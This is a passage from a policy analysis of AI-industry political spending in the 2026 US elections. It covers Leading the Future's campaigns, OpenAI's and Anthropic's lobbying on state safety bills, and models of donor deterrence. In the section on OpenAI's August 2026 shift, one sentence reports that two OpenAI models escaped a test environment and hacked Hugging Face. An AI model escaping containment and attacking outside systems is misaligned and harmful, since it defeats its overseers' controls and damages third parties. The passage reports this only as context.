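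Ron Conway, another founding backer, regretted giving to the network, according to Jay Carney, who works for him. Hashim and Irwin connect his regret to a mistake Fairshake had also made, taking money from donors in both parties and then angering some of them by helping the other side. Conway is a major Democratic donor, and by late October pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. His known gift was only $500,000, so losing him mattered more for the network's reputation than for its budget. The network reported no new donations from July to September.

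Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan's paraphrase. The conservative site Townhall went further in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). Altman is well informed, but he did not donate to Leading the Future, and OpenAI had spent months trying to distance itself from the network. He also spoke a month before the general election.

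Leading the Future has defended its work mainly by describing its goals. After the New York primary, its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Its leaders had said much the same in 2025. A better defence would be that it now has allies in safe seats in both parties, but no one can judge that claim until Congress votes on AI.

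### Forecasts for the new Congress

Analysts expect the Congress that meets in January 2027 to be much harder for the industry. The day after the election, Hashim wrote that strong AI legislation looked far more likely, with Democrats on course for as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that voters endorsed AI safeguards and that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

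Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a majority of 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. With margins like these, a few legislators sympathetic to the industry could block a bill or trade their votes for preemption.

Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predict in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats will also disagree among themselves, because the landslide brought in many different kinds of Democrats with little agreement on what to do about AI. Leading the Future still has money for the next election. Hashim and Irwin expect its remaining donors to give up the two-party approach and regroup for 2028 with a much more partisan plan.

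## What the spending shows about motives

The record suggests that OpenAI and the leaders of Leading the Future mainly wanted one national rule instead of many state laws, while Andreessen Horowitz seems more opposed to binding safety rules in general. The Leading the Future network probably also meant its attack on Alex Bores as a warning to other legislators, but it did not follow up on that warning. It is harder to test whether sincere belief motivated the spending, because people who expect AI to do great good also tend to own shares in AI companies.

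### Six explanations

Spenders who want to block binding rules would likely fight them at both the state and federal levels and oppose the legislators most likely to pass them. Spenders who want one national rule would likely fight state laws but accept a federal law, even a fairly demanding one, and lose interest in a state law once it matched other states' laws.

Deterrence means punishing one legislator so that others decide not to act. It requires a public attack with a clear reason, a target who can lose, and a second attack if someone ignores the first. Deterrence is a method, so a group can combine it with either of the first two goals.

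A company that wants an advantage over its rivals would probably ask for rules that cost them more than they cost it. A company that wants access for other business, such as government contracts or data centre permits, would probably give to candidates who are likely to win and avoid making enemies. Spenders who sincerely believe that restricting AI does more harm than good would probably keep that position when it becomes unpopular or expensive, and change it only when they learn something new.

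The table applies these predictions to Leading the Future and its main backers up to the New York primary in June 2026. "Yes" means the explanation fits the observation, "No" means it predicts the opposite, and a dash means it predicts neither. An asterisk marks observations that fit at least three explanations.

| Observation | Block rules | One national rule | Deter | Beat rivals | Access | Belief |
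|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets: attacked Bores publicly* | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| Targets: left Wiener and Lasher alone | No | No | No | – | Yes | No |
| Targets: backed candidates who want AI regulated | No | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Ads: mostly avoided AI* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issues: sought preemption with no federal rules ready | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
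| Issues: also lobbied on copyright and infrastructure | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Timing: launched eight weeks after the moratorium failed* | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Donors: hold large stakes in AI companies* | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Donors: the Brockmans gave as much to Trump's super PAC | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

The four observations marked with an asterisk are each consistent with a wish to block regulation, a wish for a national rule, and sincere belief, so they don't distinguish between these three motives. They include the facts that commentators cite most, such as the donors' financial stakes. The advertisements are the least useful evidence, since any group that wants to win will avoid a subject that voters dislike.

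The network's choice of allies is more informative. In May 2026 it endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Axios reported that all three had said AI needs regulation, citing privacy, jobs and the environment among their reasons. A group that wanted no rules would have had little reason to pick them. But a politician risks little by saying that AI needs regulation, and a group looking for allies in Congress might have picked the same people.

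The network did not attack Scott Wiener or Micah Lasher, which is weak evidence against four explanations in the table. Wiener was hard to beat, and Lasher was one of two leading candidates in a Manhattan primary, where the network could not easily have attacked both. Even a spender that strongly opposed Wiener and Lasher might have left them alone to save money.

A desire for access best explains the gifts to President Trump. In 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and the same amount to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early gifts to Trump brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Some of those returns may have come anyway, because the administration already favoured light regulation. A desire for access explains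 Leading the Future less well, because publicly attacking candidates makes enemies and the network's support for Democrats irritated Trump's staff.

### The risk-risk argument

The spenders' own case against state safety laws is a risk-risk argument, which holds that restricting a technology creates dangers of its own. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) put most of it into one sentence of a letter to Wiener about SB 1047. The firm wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's position as the global leader in technology, and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Leading the Future said much the same at its launch, when it promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China (Fortune (2025)). Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

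1. AI will bring large benefits, and safety rules delay or prevent some of them.
2. If American developers slow down, China may take the lead, which would be dangerous.
3. The cost of complying falls hardest on small firms.
4. Together, these losses are larger than the harm the rules would prevent.

The first premise is true of some rules. In August 2026 OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But that work involved rebuilding the systems that contain the models, whereas the state laws of 2025 mostly required companies to publish plans and report incidents.

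NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, made a more specific complaint when it asked for a veto of Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors. It wrote that nobody had yet developed standards for such audits, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. It predicted that this would discourage investment in Illinois and perhaps across the country. The lack of standards is a real problem for the first few years. But the audit rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a penalty of less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue is unlikely to change where they invest.

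The industry argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of Leading the Future said that Bores's legislation would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, Newsio reported. This argument justifies opposing the RAISE Act only if the act would delay American developers long enough to matter in the race with China, and neither statement estimates the delay.

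People also disagree about the size of the Chinese threat. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July 2026 that alarm in Washington over recent Chinese models might be unwarranted. People can also fear a Chinese lead without opposing safety laws. Anthropic shares that fear and lobbied for tighter chip export controls, which would slow Chinese developers directly.

The third premise is the weakest for these bills. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the threshold for the audits as $500 million in revenue, which a startup without a lawyer is very unlikely to have. California's SB 53 uses the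 same revenue threshold for large developers.

Dickinson (2026) makes a better version of the small-firm argument in the law review article *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that legislatures have repeatedly responded to new technologies with hasty rules that protect established companies. Large companies are the best organised participants in lawmaking, so they shape the rules meant to restrain them. Legislators also have to guess how the technology will develop, and the rules are hard to update when they guess wrong. An exemption for small firms doesn't fully answer this argument, because a later legislature could lower the threshold, and a growing startup will eventually cross it.

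Dickinson concludes that courts should mostly apply existing general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. That is an argument against special AI statutes of any kind, including the national framework that Leading the Future says it wants. It supports the network's main demand much less than it supports Andreessen Horowitz's view that the law should deal with harmful uses.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the spenders' statements hardly address. If a safety law cost developers $50 million a year in total, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. If the law also delayed a valuable medicine, it would have to prevent far more harm to be worth passing. Nobody knows these numbers well, and reasonable people can disagree about them. But someone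 who lists only a rule's downsides, without considering the harm it would prevent, has not yet made a risk-risk argument.

The spenders can be sincere even though their premises are weak. In December 2025, Greg Brockman explained his political giving by writing that the country must work with builders and researchers so that AI is "developed responsibly at home" and America stays competitive, according to Business Insider (2026). He may well believe that, but the statement is so general that most supporters of the RAISE Act could have agreed with it.

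### How deterrence would work

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future was telling legislators that it would target them if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. A legislator who takes that seriously will hold back if

*p × C > G*,

where *p* is the chance of an attack, *C* is what an attack would cost the legislator, and *G* is the gain from sponsoring the bill. The gain can include votes, donations and the satisfaction of passing a good law. All three are the legislator's own estimates, so a threat can work even if the network never intended to carry it out.

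For a rough estimate, assume that 260 state legislators, about as many as signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, were watching the Bores race closely. Leading the Future's super PACs raised about $76 million, enough for nine attacks as expensive as the $8.2 million one on Bores. If all 260 sponsored safety bills and the network spent everything on attacks, each would have about a 3.5 percent chance of being attacked. If an attack lowers a candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, this risk lowers each sponsor's chance by an average of 0.7 points, and sponsoring a popular bill could easily raise it by more than that.

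The estimated risk is higher for legislators who want to move up. If only 20 of the 260 were running for Congress and the network concentrated on them, each would face a 45 percent chance of an attack and an expected loss of nine points. Few bills gain a sponsor that much. On these assumptions, the threat should worry ambitious legislators and hardly affect the rest. Spending on state races could extend the threat to more legislators, because those campaigns are much cheaper.

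The $8.2 million spent against Bores could still have been good value for the network if it deterred other legislators. It works out to about $31,500 for each of 260 legislators. If 5 percent of them, or 13, dropped a bill because of what happened to Bores, the network paid about $630,000 for each one. Attacking all 13 on the same scale would have cost $107 million, more than its super PACs ever raised. If nobody dropped a bill, the money only kept Bores out of Congress, and a co-sponsor of the same act won the seat.

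*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) presents a formal model of how unspent money can influence politicians. Two candidates compete, and an interest group wants a policy that voters mildly dislike. The group threatens to give a sum *T* to the opponent of either candidate who refuses to support the policy. It may also offer gifts to the candidates who agree.

Supporting the policy loses candidate A some votes, and the model measures that support by the campaign money needed to win them back. Candidate A will agree as long as this loss, after counting any gifts, is no worse than facing an opponent with *T* more to spend. In the simplest version, the most support the group can get from A is therefore

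*support from A = T + gift to A − gift to B*.

Suppose the group threatens to spend $10,000 against either candidate if they refuse to support it, and gives the stronger candidate $2,000. The stronger candidate provides support worth $12,000 and the weaker one $8,000. The group has bought $20,000 of support for $2,000, but the public record shows only the small gift. In a close race, the group does best by giving nothing and threatening both candidates. In a one-sided race, it concentrates on the likely winner, whose support matters most.

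Chamon and Kaplan apply this to the American sugar industry, which gained about $1 billion from government support in 1998. Its PACs gave only $1.2 million to House candidates in that election cycle. But 11 of them had enough in reserve to threaten each House winner with a donation of $10,000, the legal maximum, to an opponent. Across 435 races, those threats add up to $48 million, 40 times what the PACs gave. The PACs can use the same reserves to threaten every race at once because they don't have to spend the money if the threats work.

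Legal limits on contributions kept the sugar industry's threats small. Chamon and Kaplan expected the 2010 court rulings that created super PACs to increase interest groups' influence. They also expected that large groups might spend less, since threats alone would often be enough.

Leading the Future fits part of this model. Chamon and Kaplan class a group as a special interest if it gives neither party more than 75 percent of its money, and they predict that such groups favour likely winners. The network gave about 65 percent of its supportive spending to Republicans, and many of its candidates held safe seats. However, Public First also split its money evenly enough to meet the definition. This pattern suggests that a group focuses on one issue, but it can't show whether the group's motive is money or conviction.

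The attack on Bores fits the model badly. In the model, a threat that works is never carried out, so an actual attack means the threat failed or came too late. Here it came too late, because New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act two months before Leading the Future existed. The attack makes sense as deterrence only if the network was trying to build a reputation it could use later. Chamon and Kaplan note that groups often punish incumbents in primaries, but their model covers only general elections.

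A super PAC's reputation for punishing candidates who defy it also depends on how much money it has. Leading the Future had $51.2 million left at the end of June 2026, enough for about six more attacks of the same size. If ten candidates had defied it at once, it would have lacked the money to attack at least four of them on that scale.

The model also has only one interest group, whereas the AI networks opposed each other. If a rival promises to spend *D* to defend a candidate who refuses, the most support the first group can extract without gifts falls to *T − D*. In New York, the industry spent $8.2 million against Bores and his defenders spent more than $18 million, so on this measure he gained by refusing. Other candidates couldn't count on the same help, because Public First put well over half of its early election spending into his race. Still, the rival money must have made the threat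 less frightening.

Hashim predicted in *The AI midterms have already begun* that the Bores and Wiener campaigns would test whether supporting AI safety gets a candidate "crushed by tech company money". One lost narrowly and the other won. The clearest evidence against widespread deterrence comes from Illinois, one of the first four states the network named. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously, and the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Legislators who feared the network would have been unlikely to vote that way, though by then they could see that OpenAI supported the bill.

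### The policy shifts of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI supported a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have protected developers from liability if their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This protection would have applied as long as the developers had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called the approach "pretty indefensible". Another legal scholar, Anat Lior, said that a company's state of mind is usually irrelevant to its liability for highly dangerous activities.

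OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Within weeks it dropped its support for the bill and endorsed SB 315, which requires safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly independent audits. OpenAI then suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could together set the standard for federal law. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called this "reverse federalism", according to Transformer.

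The change counts against the idea that OpenAI simply wanted to block binding rules. It fits well with the explanation that OpenAI wanted a national rule, because three large states with similar laws come close to a single standard. Crowell & Moring describes the result as "essentially a national framework". A company that operates nationwide has to meet the strictest of the three laws anyway, so OpenAI may have seen supporting the Illinois audits as a fair trade for consistency.

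OpenAI had other reasons to change its position. Its employees had objected to the liability bill, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had recognized where political opinion was heading. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning it.

AI had also advanced. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Anthropic's model Mythos was so capable that the Trump administration, which had ended federal safety testing requirements in its first week, began to consider reviewing new models. A sincere opponent of regulation could have changed position for the same reason. All of this happened within a few months, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which reason mattered most.

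In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The company wanted developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements. The request came a month after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or wanted to repair its reputation, or both.

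Leading the Future's shift is weaker evidence because the network and its nonprofit endorsed the RAISE Act and SB 315 only after the legislatures had passed them, when doing so meant giving up little. Still, the endorsements suggest that the network could accept state laws that resembled one another.

CNBC reports that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one New York adopted. The network could therefore consistently support the final act and oppose its sponsor. This reason also fits the national-rule explanation, since the final act was closer to California's law. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill, and the network spent nothing to oppose him. Bores was the more prominent sponsor, which would matter most if the network wanted to warn other legislators.

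The groups close to Andreessen Horowitz did not change their position. The American Innovators Network, which the firm backs, opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. Some of that opposition could still reflect a wish for uniform rules, because the network fought the RAISE Act before New York brought it into line with California, and it objected mainly to the audits in SB 315, which no other state required. But Andreessen Horowitz had also opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. Since the firm objected to the first bill and to both strict and light ones, it probably objects to the rules themselves.

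Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation spent a year keeping Washington from governing AI, partly by delaying a federal framework, while Illinois went ahead. Resisting federal legislation was a mistake for anyone who wanted a single national rule, but it makes sense for people who wanted no rules at all and expected the states to give up.

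### The capture charge against Anthropic

Critics accuse Anthropic more often than other companies of seeking an advantage over rivals. In a late 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged people to take their fear of it seriously. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups, according to the Washington Examiner.

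Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a blog post that stressed the company's cooperation with the Trump administration. The post addressed the complaint that Anthropic was hostile to the administration better than it addressed the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic has also denied more generally that it supports policies for its own benefit, and it says the country can't wait for Congress.

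The charge is plausible in theory. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that the most capable models cost a great deal to train and very little to run for each extra user. The largest developers therefore have the lowest average costs, and the market tends towards one or a few companies. The paper warns that such companies may lobby to keep newcomers out. A rule that adds a fixed cost for every company would help them do so.

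The rules that Anthropic supported mostly don't work that way. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not the startups Sacks was worried about. The law could still hurt a mid-sized rival that is about to cross the threshold. Requiring safety frameworks also burdens companies that already publish them, as Anthropic did, less than companies that don't. These advantages are small, and OpenAI and Google, which also published frameworks, would share them.

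Anthropic's position on liability is harder to explain as self-interest. Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, but Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, another Illinois bill, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI has many more ordinary users and would probably have faced more of those claims, so Anthropic's support could have had a competitive motive. Opposing SB 3444 also carried little risk, because the bill was likely to fail. Even so, a company that cared only about its own costs would have supported SB 3444 or kept quiet.

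Sacks's second claim is weaker because Anthropic had done little to promote the early state bills. Sacks also had his own investments in AI, so he was not a neutral critic.

Access doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well either. The company had government business to protect, including a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August 2025 it offered its products to all three branches of government for $1. But it also argued publicly with the White House and entered a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. A company that put its government business first would have avoided both.

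OpenAI faced the same charge when it asked California for stricter rules. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules spread to smaller ones. OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the protections might also be necessary.

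### Donors, companies and personal expression

The people who funded Leading the Future are separate from the companies they work for, and it would be wrong to infer OpenAI's motives from donors on either side. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and other OpenAI employees gave to the opposing side. Inc. (2026) reported that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Employees also gave to Guardrails Alliance, which had raised about $742,000 by the end of June and hoped to reach $15 million.

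The objection is weaker for Andreessen Horowitz, because Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm and its lobbying has closely matched their political giving. It doesn't apply to Meta, because the company paid for its state committees itself.

A person's financial interest and beliefs are also difficult to separate. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases has good reason to invest in it, and will then lose money if a law slows it down. The Campaign Legal Center attributes the donors' spending to their financial interest, but they would have the same interest if they were all sincere. The best evidence of sincerity is a position that goes against its holder's own interests. Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield is a modest example, and so are the donations OpenAI employees made to candidates opposed by their own president's super PAC. The record has no equally clear example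 among Leading the Future's main donors.

Some donors may not be seeking results. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) starts from a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972, which is why companies don't give far more if donations buy policy. In 2000 defence contractors and their staff gave about $13 million and received contracts worth $134 billion. No normal investment pays that well, and if donations did, many more companies would make them. Yet 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

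Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that donations buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also measured how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce from 1978 to 1994, on a scale from 0 to 100. An extra $60,000 from company PACs moved the score by two points at most, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own record over time, the effect of money disappeared.

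Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder see most political giving as a kind of consumption, like giving to charity. In their view, people give because they care about politics, enjoy taking part or are asked by friends. Among 94 top executives at 12 large corporations, the average donor gave $7,500 over two years, about 0.05 percent of their pay. That was close to the share of national income that Americans spent on campaigns. Chamon and Kaplan instead argue that visible donations are small because interest groups get most of their influence by threatening to fund a politician's opponents.

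The puzzle also applies to AI. Leading the Future's super PACs raised about $76 million, less than 0.2 percent of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which the Campaign Legal Center puts at $41 billion. But the 2003 study describes a period when donations were small. In the 2000 election, all PACs together spent only $20 million on independent expenditures, less than the Brockmans alone gave Leading the Future.

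Even a very large donation can be personal expression, because people spend more on consumption as they get richer. A $25 million gift is half a percent of a $5 billion fortune. But Andreessen and Horowitz look more like investors than people expressing a view, because they had already used the same method for crypto and they paid their AI pledge in full. Brockman better fits the theory that donations are a form of consumption, since he stopped giving when the super PAC caused trouble with his colleagues, before anyone knew whether it had defeated Bores.
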